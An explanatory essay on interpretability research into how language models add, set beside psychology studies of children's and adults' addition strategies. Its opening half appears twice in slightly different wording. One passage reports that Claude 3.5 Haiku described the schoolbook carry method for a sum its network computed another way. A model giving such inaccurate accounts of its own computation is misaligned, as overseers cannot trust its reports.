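# Do language models add numbers the way people do?

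## The column method, and how a language model produces a sum

Large language models such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini are programs that learn to predict what comes next in a passage from very large amounts of text. Nobody programs a rule for addition into them, but they can give the sum of two short numbers immediately. When a user asks how they got it, they typically describe the method children learn at school, adding the digits column by column from the right and carrying. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have tried to find out whether that description is true. Psychologists had long before asked a similar question about people, who also add in more than one way and do not always describe their method correctly.

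### The column method

The schoolbook procedure, or column method, works through the operands (the numbers to add) one column at a time. Write a_0 and b_0 for the units digits of the two operands, a_1 and b_1 for the tens digits, and so on to the left. The carry c_k is the amount that comes into column k from the column on its right. Nothing comes into the units column, so the procedure starts with

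c_0 = 0

and then, for each column from right to left, computes the answer digit and the next carry:

s_k = (a_k + b_k + c_k) mod 10

c_(k+1) = floor((a_k + b_k + c_k) / 10)

"Mod 10" keeps the last digit of the column total, and "floor" rounds down, so the second line gives the number of tens to carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) gives the same formulas for any number of operands. With two operands, the carry is never more than 1, because the largest possible column total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. If a carry remains after the leftmost column, it becomes the first digit of the answer.

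For 36 + 59 the work looks like this:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Write | Carry out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units (k = 0) | 6 and 9 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens (k = 1) | 3 and 5 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The answer is 95. Without the carry it would have been 85.

Whether a column passes a carry to the left depends mostly on its own two digits. It always does if they add up to 10 or more and never does if they add up to 8 or less. If they add up to 9, the column passes a carry only if it receives one. In 147 + 255, the units add up to 12, the carry raises the middle column from 9 to 10, and the carry from the middle column makes the hundreds digit 4. In 555555555 + 444444448, the carry from the units column runs through the other eight columns and raises each from 9 to 10.

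The formulas don't specify how anyone gets 6 + 9 = 15. One person recalls it and another counts on from 9. Both are using the column method, which is only one of the ways people add.

### Tokens and the forward pass

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or groups of digits. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes how several models from 2024 and 2025 tokenize numbers. The tokenizer of GPT-4o and GPT-5 cuts a string of digits into groups of three from the left, with any remaining one or two digits forming the last group. Token counts suggest that Claude Opus 4.1 does the same, while Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 appear to take every digit separately. Tokenization has also changed within model families. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026),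 early Llama models used single digits, while newer ones have a token for every number of up to three digits.

Grouping from the left splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, where a person would write 1,234,567. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports that when commas forced the models to group from the right, accuracy on the same sums rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. A person adding on paper would hardly notice where the commas are, so this is a difference from human adding, although the accuracy gap between the two groupings narrowed in larger models.

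The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and keeps one such running vector for every position in the text. This is the residual stream. A stack of layers then works on it, and each layer has two parts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, summarise the division of labour: attention layers move information between positions, and MLP layers ("multi-layer perceptrons", which consist of many simple units called neurons) process the information within each position. Each part reads the residual stream and adds its result back to it. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

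x becomes x + attention(x), and then x becomes x + MLP(x)

In "36+59=", the vector at the equals sign starts out with no information about either operand. Attention has to bring that information from the earlier positions, and the MLP layers can then combine it. After the last layer, the network converts this vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model picks one token, usually a likely one, and appends it to the text.

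Each run of the network from input to next token is called a forward pass. To produce another token, the network runs again on the text with the last token added. The number of layers is fixed, so a forward pass allows the same depth of computation for a two-digit sum as for a fifty-digit one, whereas the column method needs a step for every column.

Token size therefore also determines how much of a sum the network has to compute at once. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives the example of 347 + 231. A model with three-digit tokens writes 578 as one token, so it has to compute the whole answer in a single forward pass. A model with single-digit tokens needs only the 5 in that pass and can leave the 7 and the 8 to later ones. The paper treats these as two fundamentally different tasks, so a finding about one kind of model may not apply to the other.

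### The leftmost digit comes first

A model that gives the sum directly, with no written working, has to start with the highest digit, which the column method produces last (*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, 2026). For 36 + 59, a model that writes one digit at a time has to begin with 9, which is 3 + 5 plus a carry from a column it has not written yet. Changing the last digit of one number can change every digit of the sum. For example, 147 + 252 is 399, but 147 + 253 is 400.

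There are still ways to find the first digit without working through the columns in order. The carry into column k is 1 exactly when the parts of the two operands to the right of that column add up to at least 10^k. For the first digit of 147 + 281, a rough estimate is enough to show that 47 + 81 is more than 100. For 147 + 253, the estimate has to be exact, because 47 + 53 is exactly 100. Baeumel and colleagues argue that several models use a shortcut based only on the next column.

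A model can also avoid the problem by using a scratchpad, where it writes intermediate working before the answer. It can write the column sums from right to left, and each written carry then becomes input for later forward passes. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* instead trains a model on GASING, a teaching method that adds from the left, so that the steps and the text run in the same direction. Some commercial systems use a program to compute the sum. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually computed the answer with a short Python script, and answers computed this way are not evidence of how the network adds.

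### Working, computation and report

Someone who asks whether a model adds like a person could mean its written working, the computation inside the network that produces the answer, or the explanation the model gives afterwards. Each has a human counterpart (the columns on the page, the steps in the head, and what the person says about those steps), and the three may not match.

The best-known case comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, for 36 + 59 in one word. It answered 95 without writing out any working. Asked how, it described the method taught in school, saying that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when the researchers traced its computation, they found that it had worked out the sum's approximate size and its last digit in parallel.

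Their explanation is that the model learns to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, and separately learns to produce sums through whatever internal changes make the right number more likely. If so, we should expect a model to describe the column method however it actually adds, so the description is weak evidence for or against its using that method.

Written working is harder to judge because it can feed into the answer. But the network generates a line such as "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" over several forward passes, and it may get the 15 by a method unrelated to columns. A correct column also doesn't prove that the final answer came from it. The network could compute the sum without using the written working, much as a pupil might fill in the columns after doing the sum in their head.

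Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, gives some evidence that a model's written working and its internal computation can also change independently. He compared published versions of Olmo-3 7B, an open model, from successive phases of post-training, the training that follows the initial text prediction. Information about carries was about equally easy to read from the internal activity of the first and last versions. But when he gave each version the working written by the others, all of them answered more accurately from the last version's text. He tested one small model family and counted only completed responses, so I would not expect the exact pattern to hold everywhere.

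## The column method, and how a language model produces a sum

Large language models such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Nobody programs a rule for addition into them, but they can still give the sum of two short numbers immediately. When a user asks how they got it, they typically describe the method children learn at school, which is to add the digits column by column from the right and carry. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have tried to find out whether that description is true. Psychologists had long before asked a similar question about people, who also add in more than one way and do not always describe their method correctly.

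### The column method

The schoolbook procedure, or column method, works through the operands (the numbers to add) one column at a time. Write a_0 and b_0 for the units digits of the two operands, a_1 and b_1 for the tens digits, and so on to the left. The carry c_k is the amount that comes into column k from the column on its right. Nothing comes into the units column, so the procedure starts with

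c_0 = 0

and then, for each column from right to left, computes the answer digit and the next carry:

s_k = (a_k + b_k + c_k) mod 10

c_(k+1) = floor((a_k + b_k + c_k) / 10)

"Mod 10" keeps the last digit of the column total, and "floor" rounds down, so the second line gives the number of tens in that total. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) gives the same formulas for any number of operands. With two operands the carry is never more than 1, because the largest column total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. If a carry remains after the leftmost column, it becomes the first digit of the answer.

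For 36 + 59 the work looks like this:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Write | Carry out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units (k = 0) | 6 and 9 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens (k = 1) | 3 and 5 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The answer is 95. Without the carry it would have been 85.

A column passes a carry to the left if its own two digits add up to 10 or more, and never does if they add up to 8 or less. If they add up to 9, it passes a carry only if it receives one from the right. In 147 + 255, the units add up to 12, the carry raises the middle column from 9 to 10, and the next carry raises the hundreds digit from 3 to 4. In 555555555 + 444444448, a single carry from the units column runs through eight columns whose digits add up to 9 and changes the result in every one of them.

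The formulas don't specify how a person gets 6 + 9 = 15. One person may recall the sum and another may count on from 9, and both are using the column method, which is itself only one of the ways people add.

### Tokens and the forward pass

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or groups of digits. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes how several models from 2024 and 2025 split numbers. The tokenizer of GPT-4o and GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, leaving any remaining one or two digits at the end. Token counts suggest that Claude Opus 4.1 does the same, while Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 appear to take each digit separately. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), early Llama models used single digits, while newer ones have a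 token for every number of up to three digits.

Grouping digits from the left splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, where a person would write 1,234,567. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports that using commas to force grouping from the right raised accuracy on the same sums from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. This differs from human adding, since a person adding on paper would hardly notice where the commas are, although the gap between the two groupings narrowed in larger models.

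The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and keeps one such running vector for every position in the text. This is the residual stream. A stack of layers then works on it, and each layer has two parts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, summarise the division of labour: attention layers move information between positions, and MLP layers ("multi-layer perceptrons", which consist of many simple units called neurons) process the information within each position. Each part reads the residual stream and adds its result back to it. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

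x becomes x + attention(x), and then x becomes x + MLP(x)

In "36+59=", the vector at the equals sign initially contains no information about either operand. Attention must move that information there from earlier positions, and the MLP layers can then combine it. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the equals sign into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, usually a likely one, and appends it to the text.

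That run from input to next token is called a forward pass. To produce another token, the network runs again on the text with the last token added. The number of layers is fixed, so a forward pass allows the same depth of computation for a two-digit sum as for a fifty-digit one, whereas the column method needs another step for each extra column.

Token size therefore also determines how much of a sum the network must compute at once. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives the example of 347 + 231. A model with three-digit tokens writes 578 as one token, so it must compute the entire answer in a single forward pass. A model with single-digit tokens must compute only the 5 in the first pass and can leave the 7 and the 8 to later passes. The paper treats these as fundamentally different tasks, so a finding about one kind of model may not hold for the other.

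### The leftmost digit comes first

*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model giving a sum directly, with no written working, must predict the highest digit first, while the column method produces that digit last. For 36 + 59, a model that writes one digit at a time has to begin with 9, which is 3 + 5 plus a carry from a column it has not yet written. A small change on the right can change every digit to its left, as when 147 + 252 = 399 becomes 147 + 253 = 400.

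There are ways to find the first digit of a sum without working through the columns in order. Counting the units column as column 0, the carry into column k is 1 exactly when the parts of the two operands to the right of that column add up to at least 10^k. For 147 + 281, a rough estimate is enough to see that 47 + 81 exceeds 100, so the first digit is 4. For 147 + 253, the calculation has to be exact, because 47 + 53 is exactly 100. Baeumel and colleagues argue that several models use a shortcut that considers only the next column to the right.

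A model can also avoid the problem by writing intermediate working, called a scratchpad, before the answer. It can write the column sums from right to left, and each carry it writes becomes input for later forward passes. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* instead uses GASING, a teaching method that adds from the left, so that the steps follow the order in which the text is written. Some commercial systems use a program to compute the sum. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually computed the answer with a short Python script, and such answers are not evidence of how the network adds.

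### Working, computation and report

The question of whether a model adds like a person could be about the written working, the computation inside the network that produces the answer, or the account the model gives afterwards. The human counterparts are the columns on the page, the steps in the head, and what the person says about them. The three may not match.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95 without any written working. Asked how, it described the method taught in school, saying it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their trace of the computation showed that the network had instead estimated the rough size of the sum and worked out the last digit in parallel.

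Their explanation is that the model learns to explain sums separately from learning to produce them. It learns to explain them by imitating the explanations in its training text, and to produce them through whatever internal changes make the right number more likely. If so, a model would describe the column method however it actually adds, so its description is weak evidence for or against its using that method.

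Written working is harder to judge, since the network can use it to produce the answer. But the network generates a line such as "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" over several forward passes, and it may get the 15 by a method unrelated to columns. A correct column also doesn't prove that the final answer came from it. The network could ignore the written working and compute the sum afresh, much as a pupil might fill in the columns after doing the sum mentally.

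*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) gives some evidence that a model's written working can change while its internal computation, as far as anyone can read it, stays much the same. The study compares versions of Olmo-3 7B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate stages, from successive phases of the training that follows initial text prediction. Information about carries was about equally easy to read from the internal activity of the first and last versions. But when Dalton gave each version the working written by the others, all of them answered more accurately from the last version's text. This is one small model family, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

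### Retrieval, algorithm, heuristic

A model could compute a sum in several ways. One is retrieval, which means recalling the sum from memory without working it out. This is feasible for small numbers, since there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of operands from 0 to 99. But there are about 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit operands, and no training text contains more than a tiny fraction of them. A model that relied on retrieval alone would do well on sums that occur often in its training text and fail on sums that don't occur there, even if the carries were easy. Dalton searched the public post-training data and found little exact overlap with the four- and six-digit test sums, though the initial training text could still have contained some of them.

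An algorithm is a fixed procedure that gives the exact result for any input. Dalton roughly defines a conventional algorithm as an explicit procedure that ordinary software could carry out without a learned model, and the column method fits this definition. Such algorithms produce intermediate results, each with a specific role. If a network uses the column method on 36 + 59, it must store the carry somewhere, and changing that carry from 1 to 0 should change the answer from 95 to 85 without affecting the ones digit.

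A heuristic is a simple rule that uses one property of the operands to narrow down the answer. "If the operands end in 6 and 9, the sum ends in 5" is a heuristic, and so is "if one is near 36 and the other near 60, the sum is in the nineties". Together these two rules give 95, because it is the only number in the nineties that ends in 5. A good enough collection of heuristics can therefore be as accurate as an algorithm, so we can't tell from a test score which one a model uses.

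Disabling parts of the model can help show whether it uses the column method or separate rules for the last digit and the approximate size. Suppose the correct sum is 95. If the model uses separate rules, disabling the last-digit rule should produce an answer near 95 with the wrong ending, while disabling the size rule should produce an answer that ends in 5 but is far off. In the column method, losing the units total would also lose the carry, so the tens digit would be affected too.

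Real cases can mix these. Lindsey and colleagues note that Claude 3.5 Haiku, like many people, has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers. It can then recall those sums and combine them using some larger method, as adults usually do when adding in columns on paper.

### Probes and interventions

To test any of this, researchers need to look at the activity inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some quantity, such as a carry, from that activity. The simplest kind multiplies the vector h at some layer by a set of learned weights, adds a constant and turns the result into a guess. Baeumel and colleagues used such probes to see which digits of a three-digit sum were available when the model had to write the first one. They trained the probes on 4,500 sums and tested them on 500. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, the probe for the units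 digit stayed below 24% accuracy at every layer, where guessing would get about 10%. In Llama-3 8B, which has to write all three digits as one token, the probes could recover all three.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the limits of this evidence. Probes can extract a fair amount of information even from networks with random weights. A flexible probe may also memorise its training examples, so some researchers train it on scrambled labels as well and compare the results. Most importantly, the probe is trained separately from the model, so its success is only a correlation. The information may be a leftover that no later layer uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it. A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the probe may be too weak to find information that is there.

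The probe can also indicate a carry that the network never computed. The carry out of the units column is 1 whenever the two units digits add up to more than 9. If the network stores the size of each digit in a simple enough form, the probe itself can add the two digits and compare the total with 9.

In an intervention, an experimenter changes something and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. The most common kind inside networks is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes as overwriting some activations during one run with those from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one piece of internal activity copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output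 shifts from Rome towards Paris, that piece was enough to cause the shift.

For addition, an experimenter could use 36 + 59 = 95, which has a carry, and 36 + 51 = 87, which does not. If a patch from the second sum into the first changes only the carry, the model should write 85, which is the right answer to neither sum. An answer of 87 would mean that the patch changed more than the carry, and 95 would mean that it had no effect. Any other number would suggest that the patch merely broke something. An experimenter can run a similar test on text by altering a carry in the scratchpad and checking whether the answer changes to match.

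Dalton ran experiments of the first sort on Olmo-3, using pairs of sums where swapping the carry should change only one digit of the answer. The probes could read the carry, but swapping it rarely worked. A method that learns which part of the activity to swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 test pairs for the early version of the model and 12.5% for the final one. Direct patching never produced it. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports that in small networks trained only on arithmetic, switching the deciding carry flips exactly the digit it should. So the method can succeed when there is a distinct carry. Olmo-3 might not have one, or might spread the carry over many places, or Dalton might have patched the wrong spot. These results don't show which explanation is right.

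Positive results also need careful interpretation. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect researchers measure for one component also depends on the state of the others. In a well-studied circuit of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, some components that matter only in combination looked irrelevant when patched one at a time, and others looked more important than they were. If several heuristics together produce a sum, researchers who patch them one at a time could easily miss part of the mechanism.

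## How people solve small sums: solution times and observed strategies

For a long time, psychologists studied how people add mainly by timing their answers, since they can't change a carry in someone's head to see whether the answer changes. If a child adds by counting, each extra count should take extra time, so the slowest sums should give some idea of what the child is counting.

### The min model

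Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*, timed 30 first-graders on the 21 sums that come to 5 or less. The children pressed one of six buttons to answer, and they went through the whole set on three different days. To explain the times on the third day, Suppes and Groen imagined a mental counter that a child can set to any number and then move up one step at a time. Setting the counter takes a fixed time a, and each step takes a time b, so

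time = a + b × (number of steps)

There are five simple ways to use such a counter on a sum m + n, and each needs a different number of steps:

| Method | Steps | Steps for 1 + 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start at 0 and count both operands | m + n | 5 |
| Start at the first operand and count on the second | n | 4 |
| Start at the second operand and count on the first | m | 1 |
| Start at the smaller operand and count on the larger | the larger of m and n | 4 |
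| Start at the larger operand and count on the smaller | the smaller of m and n | 1 |

The last method fitted the children's average times best, with a = 3.26 seconds and b = 0.71 seconds. Most first-grade teachers did not teach any explicit procedure for these sums, so the children probably worked this method out for themselves.

Suppes and Groen's equation describes average times only if every child uses the same method, and they cautioned that children might use different methods. The smaller operand in their sums was also always 0, 1 or 2, so special rules for adding 0 and 1 could have produced much the same pattern.

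Groen and Parkman (1972) tested the idea on sums up to 5 + 4. Their version became known as the min model, because the number of steps is the minimum of the two operands:

time = a + b × min(m, n)

Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) review Groen and Parkman's results in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*. The smaller of the two numbers best predicted first-graders' solution times, which rose by about 410 milliseconds for each unit increase in that number. Children solved ties (sums of two equal numbers, such as 3 + 3) faster. The times for ties also didn't seem to grow with the numbers, so Groen and Parkman suggested that children recall these answers from memory.

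For adults, the slope b was only about 20 milliseconds. If adults were counting, they would be counting about 50 numbers per second, which Groen and Parkman thought was implausible. They proposed that adults nearly always retrieve the answer from memory, which takes about the same time for any small sum, and count only when retrieval fails, on about 5% of trials. If counting takes about 400 milliseconds per step, as it does for children, the average slope over all trials is 0.05 × 400 = 20 milliseconds.

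### Why larger sums take longer

People answer more slowly and make more mistakes as the operands get larger, even when both have only one digit. Psychologists call this the problem-size effect. The min model attributes it to the number of counts, but if adults retrieve nearly all their answers from memory, the effect may need another explanation.

Ashcraft and Battaglia (1978) asked 12 adults to judge whether sums with a given answer were true or false. Leaving ties out, they found that the square of the correct total predicted the times better than the total itself. Butterworth, Zorzi and colleagues (2001), in *Storage and retrieval of addition facts*, give the equation:

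time = 906 + 1.15 × (m + n)², in milliseconds

This equation predicts about 962 milliseconds for 3 + 4 and about 1,238 for 8 + 9. Counting at a steady rate would give a straight line, so Ashcraft and Battaglia rejected counting and proposed that adults look up the answer in a mental table. The table has the digits 0 to 9 along two sides, and a search starts at the corner and moves outwards, so larger sums take longer to reach. To explain the curve, they supposed that the rows and columns are spaced further apart as the numbers grow.

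Later researchers mostly kept the idea that people retrieve answers from memory, but looked for other reasons why retrieval is slower for larger sums. School textbooks contain small sums more often than large ones, so people may know the small ones better. Butterworth and colleagues cite a finding that textbook frequency accounts for 15% to 25% of the variation in college students' times. Similar facts in memory may also interfere with each other. Zbrodoff (1995) tested both explanations with alphabet arithmetic, where A + 3 is D, which let her control how often people practised each problem and how similar the problems were. The size effect appeared only when she combined unequal practice with interference. On these accounts, 8 + 9 is slow because people have practised it less or confuse it with similar sums, and the size of the numbers matters only indirectly.

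The timing data could probably never have decided between these explanations. Barrouillet and Thevenot point out that in Ashcraft and Battaglia's data the total and its square correlate at 0.966, so they make nearly the same predictions. In a follow-up with 20 people, solution times correlated at 0.777 with the smaller operand, 0.737 with the total and 0.775 with the square of the total. Counting on from the larger number would produce the correlation with the smaller operand, while the correlation with the square of the total is what led Ashcraft to propose that people look sums up in a mental table.

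### The perils of averaging

Siegler (1987) described a more serious problem in "The perils of averaging data over strategies". He timed kindergarteners, first-graders and second-graders on simple sums, as earlier researchers had, but he also used the children's own reports of how they solved each one. According to the summary in *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988), the times averaged over all trials rose in a straight line with the smaller operand, as the min model predicts. But the children reported counting on from the larger number on only 36% of trials. They described five approaches, and most used at least three.

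He then sorted the times by the strategy the child had reported on each trial. On trials where children said they had counted on from the larger number, the min model accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times, more than in the data as a whole. For every other reported strategy, it accounted for less than 40%. This is good evidence that the reports were mostly right, because made-up explanations would be unlikely to match the solution times so well.

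Average solution times can fit a model that is wrong about most trials. Suppose that children count on from the larger number on 36% of trials, taking 2 seconds plus 1 second per count. On the rest, they use a strategy that takes 3 seconds whatever the sum.

| Smaller operand | Counting trials (36%) | Other trials (64%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 s | 3 s | 3.00 s |
| 2 | 4 s | 3 s | 3.36 s |
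| 3 | 5 s | 3 s | 3.72 s |
| 4 | 6 s | 3 s | 4.08 s |

The children count on about a third of the time and take one second per count when they do. Because the averages lie on a straight line, a researcher who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that children always count on, at 0.36 seconds per count. Real data are messier, since other strategies also take longer on larger sums and children use different strategies on different sums. But Groen and Parkman had already used the same arithmetic to explain the adult slope, attributing the entire effect to 5% of trials.

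Averaging over people causes similar trouble in other parts of psychology. According to *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling*, standard models of how people judge similarity often fit the averaged data very well even when they fit no individual's data.

This matters for any claim that a language model has one method of adding. Researchers usually test a proposed method on many sums and report a single figure, such as the accuracy of a probe or the share of answers that change as predicted after an intervention. Dalton, for example, swapped the carry inside Olmo-3 and rarely got the predicted answer. The swap may have been unreliable, or the model may have used a distinct carry on one kind of sum and something else on the rest. The overall percentage would look the same either way.

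The remedy is to sort the sums before averaging, for example by whether they involve a carry or how often they are likely to occur in the training text, and to check whether the explanation holds within each group. Siegler could sort his trials by what the children told him, but this is less promising with a language model, since Claude 3.5 Haiku described the column method for a sum it had solved differently. Researchers can instead trace the computation for a single sum, which avoids averaging but doesn't show whether the model treats other sums the same way. Sorting also may not fully separate the strategies, because a network can apply several simple rules to the same sum in parallel, whereas these theories of children's adding assume one strategy at a time.

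### How a child chooses a strategy

Siegler and Shrager (1984) proposed a mechanism for how children choose a strategy for a given sum, and wrote a computer simulation of it. They assumed that a child's memory links each sum to several possible answers, some of them wrong, and that each link has a strength. The set of strengths for one sum is its distribution of associations. The distribution is peaked if one answer has most of the strength and flat if several answers share it.

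When the child sees a sum, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The child recalls one answer. The chance of recalling a particular answer is its strength divided by the total strength of all the answers to that sum.
2. If the strength of that answer is above a threshold, the confidence criterion, the child says it.
3. If it isn't, the child may try to recall an answer again. After a limited number of tries, the child gives up and works the sum out, usually by counting.
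4. The answer the child finally says becomes more strongly linked to the sum, whether or not it is correct.

Here is how this would work for 3 + 4, with invented strengths for a child who is just starting to add and for the same child after a lot of practice:

| Answer | Strength early on | Strength after practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
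| 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The 5 appears because a child who has learned to count tends to continue "3, 4" with "5". The 6 and the 8 could come from miscounting.

Suppose the confidence criterion is 0.25 and the child tries twice. Early on, only 7 is strong enough to say. The child recalls it on the first try with probability 0.30, and fails at first but recalls it on the second try with probability 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. So the child answers from memory 51% of the time and counts the other 49%. After practice, the same calculation gives 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.96, so the child counts only 4% of the time.

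The criterion affects accuracy as well as speed. If it were 0.15, the beginner would also be willing to say 5 or 6, and the first try would produce a correct answer 30% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. With a criterion of 0.35, the beginner would always count instead of answering from memory, which is slower but more accurate if the child counts well.

The theory therefore predicts that children will retrieve the answers to easy sums and use counting for hard ones, without having to think about which strategy is best. Macmillan's *Young children's strategy choices in (a) addition, (b) subtraction, and (c) multiplication*, a textbook figure based on Siegler's data, fits this prediction. Children of 4 and 5 usually retrieved the answer to 2 + 2, which they found easy. For 4 + 3, which they found hard, they usually used a visible strategy such as counting from 1.

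The fourth step explains how children gradually stop needing to count. A child who counts accurately keeps saying 7 after 3 + 4, so the distribution becomes peaked and the child starts to retrieve 7 instead of counting. A child who often miscounts also strengthens the associations with 6 and 8, and so needs to count for longer. Siegler reports that children who count accurately do retrieve correct answers more often.

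He found traces of the same process in multiplication. Children who work out 8 × 4 by repeated addition sometimes add one 4 too few or too many and get 28 or 36. These are also among the most common mistakes when children recall products from memory and when adults answer under time pressure.

### Later versions, and the discovery of new strategies

In a later version of the simulation, retrieval no longer comes first automatically. The program stores the speed and accuracy of each strategy, both on the particular sum and over all sums, and combines them into a strength. The chance of using a strategy is then

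strength of that strategy / total strength of all strategies

For a sum it has not encountered before, the program rates each strategy only by its overall record. A new strategy has no record, so the program gives it temporary "novelty points" that make it more likely to be tried until there is some evidence of how well it works.

Siegler illustrates this with 9 + 1 and 5 + 5. Counting from one takes ten counts for either sum, while counting on from the larger number takes one count for 9 + 1 and five for 5 + 5. But young children find each count harder when they continue from an arbitrary number than when they start from one. If each count-on step took 2.5 times as much effort (a made-up figure), counting on would take 2.5 units of effort for 9 + 1 and 12.5 for 5 + 5, compared with 10 for counting from one. The simulation learns to count on for 9 + 1 and to count from one for 5 + 5 for a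 while, until retrieval takes over. Kindergarteners and first-graders show the same pattern.

Siegler and Shipley extended this approach in their 1995 chapter "Variation, selection, and cognitive change". The 1980s simulation could choose well among strategies it already had, but it could not invent new ones.

Siegler and a graduate student, Eric Jenkins, studied how children discover the strategy of counting on from the larger number. They gave 4- and 5-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing the strategy seven sums a day for about 30 sessions. They videotaped the children and asked them after each sum how they had solved it. Seven of the nine children discovered the strategy, some within the first five sessions and others only after 25 or more. Some knew that they had found something new and better, but others didn't, and a few said they had counted from one when the researchers could hear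 that they had started from the larger number.

Sums such as 24 + 3 make counting from one tedious. Within two sessions of their introduction, the share of counting trials on which children counted on from the larger number rose from 15% to 65%. Siegler and Jenkins reported in their full account in 1989 that the hard sums mainly led children who had already discovered this strategy to use it more. Children first used it on ordinary sums such as 2 + 5 and 3 + 1, often without any sign that they were stuck. Siegler had at first thought that the hard sums also helped children discover the strategy.

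Shrager and Siegler's 1998 model, *SCADS*, added the discovery of new strategies to the simulation. According to the paper, its behaviour resembles children's in at least eight ways. For example, it finds the same strategies as children in the same order, without trial and error or earlier failure. It also uses a new strategy on only a narrow range of sums at first, and more widely after it meets challenging ones. The match is close, but psychologists had already observed these patterns, so a different mechanism might reproduce them as well.

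In Siegler's overlapping waves theory, children use several strategies at every age, and each strategy becomes more common for a time, then less common as better ones take over. A first-grader may count from one to solve 5 + 5, count on from 9 to solve 9 + 2, and know 2 + 2 from memory, all within a few minutes. Older theories instead describe development in stages, with children counting at one age and retrieving answers from memory at the next.

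### Adults also mix strategies

Adults still use a mix of methods, though the mix has changed since childhood. LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz (1996) gave 16 adults all 100 one-digit sums and asked how they had solved each one. According to Barrouillet and Thevenot, the adults said they had retrieved the answer from memory on more than 80% of small sums, but on only 47% of sums above 10, not including ties. Another method is to change the sum into an easier one, such as turning 9 + 6 into 10 + 5.

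Mixing retrieval with slower methods can produce a problem-size effect on its own. Suppose retrieval always takes 0.8 seconds and other methods always take 1.3. If people retrieve the answers to 80% of small sums and 47% of larger ones, the average times are 0.90 and about 1.07 seconds, even though neither method is slower on larger sums. LeFevre and her colleagues concluded that this was the main cause of the effect. When they looked only at the sums that people said they had retrieved, the effect was much smaller but still present. The remaining effect is hard to interpret because only 16 people solved each sum, and each did so only once.

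Barrouillet and Thevenot analysed more precise data on the sums that adults should find easiest. Their 91 university students solved all 16 sums with operands from 1 to 4, six times each. Excluding ties such as 2 + 2, the average time rose by about 20 milliseconds whenever either operand increased by one. Groen and Parkman had found nearly the same slope for adults, but only for the smaller operand. In Barrouillet and Thevenot's data, the total predicted the times better than the smaller operand did.

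The averages again hid large differences between people. Barrouillet and Thevenot counted any slope of 5 milliseconds or less as no effect. By this standard, 15 of the 91 students showed no size effect, 32 took longer as only one of the two operands grew, and 44 took longer as either grew. The students with no effect were also the fastest, averaging 629 milliseconds against 761 for the last group, and scored best on tests of working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time).

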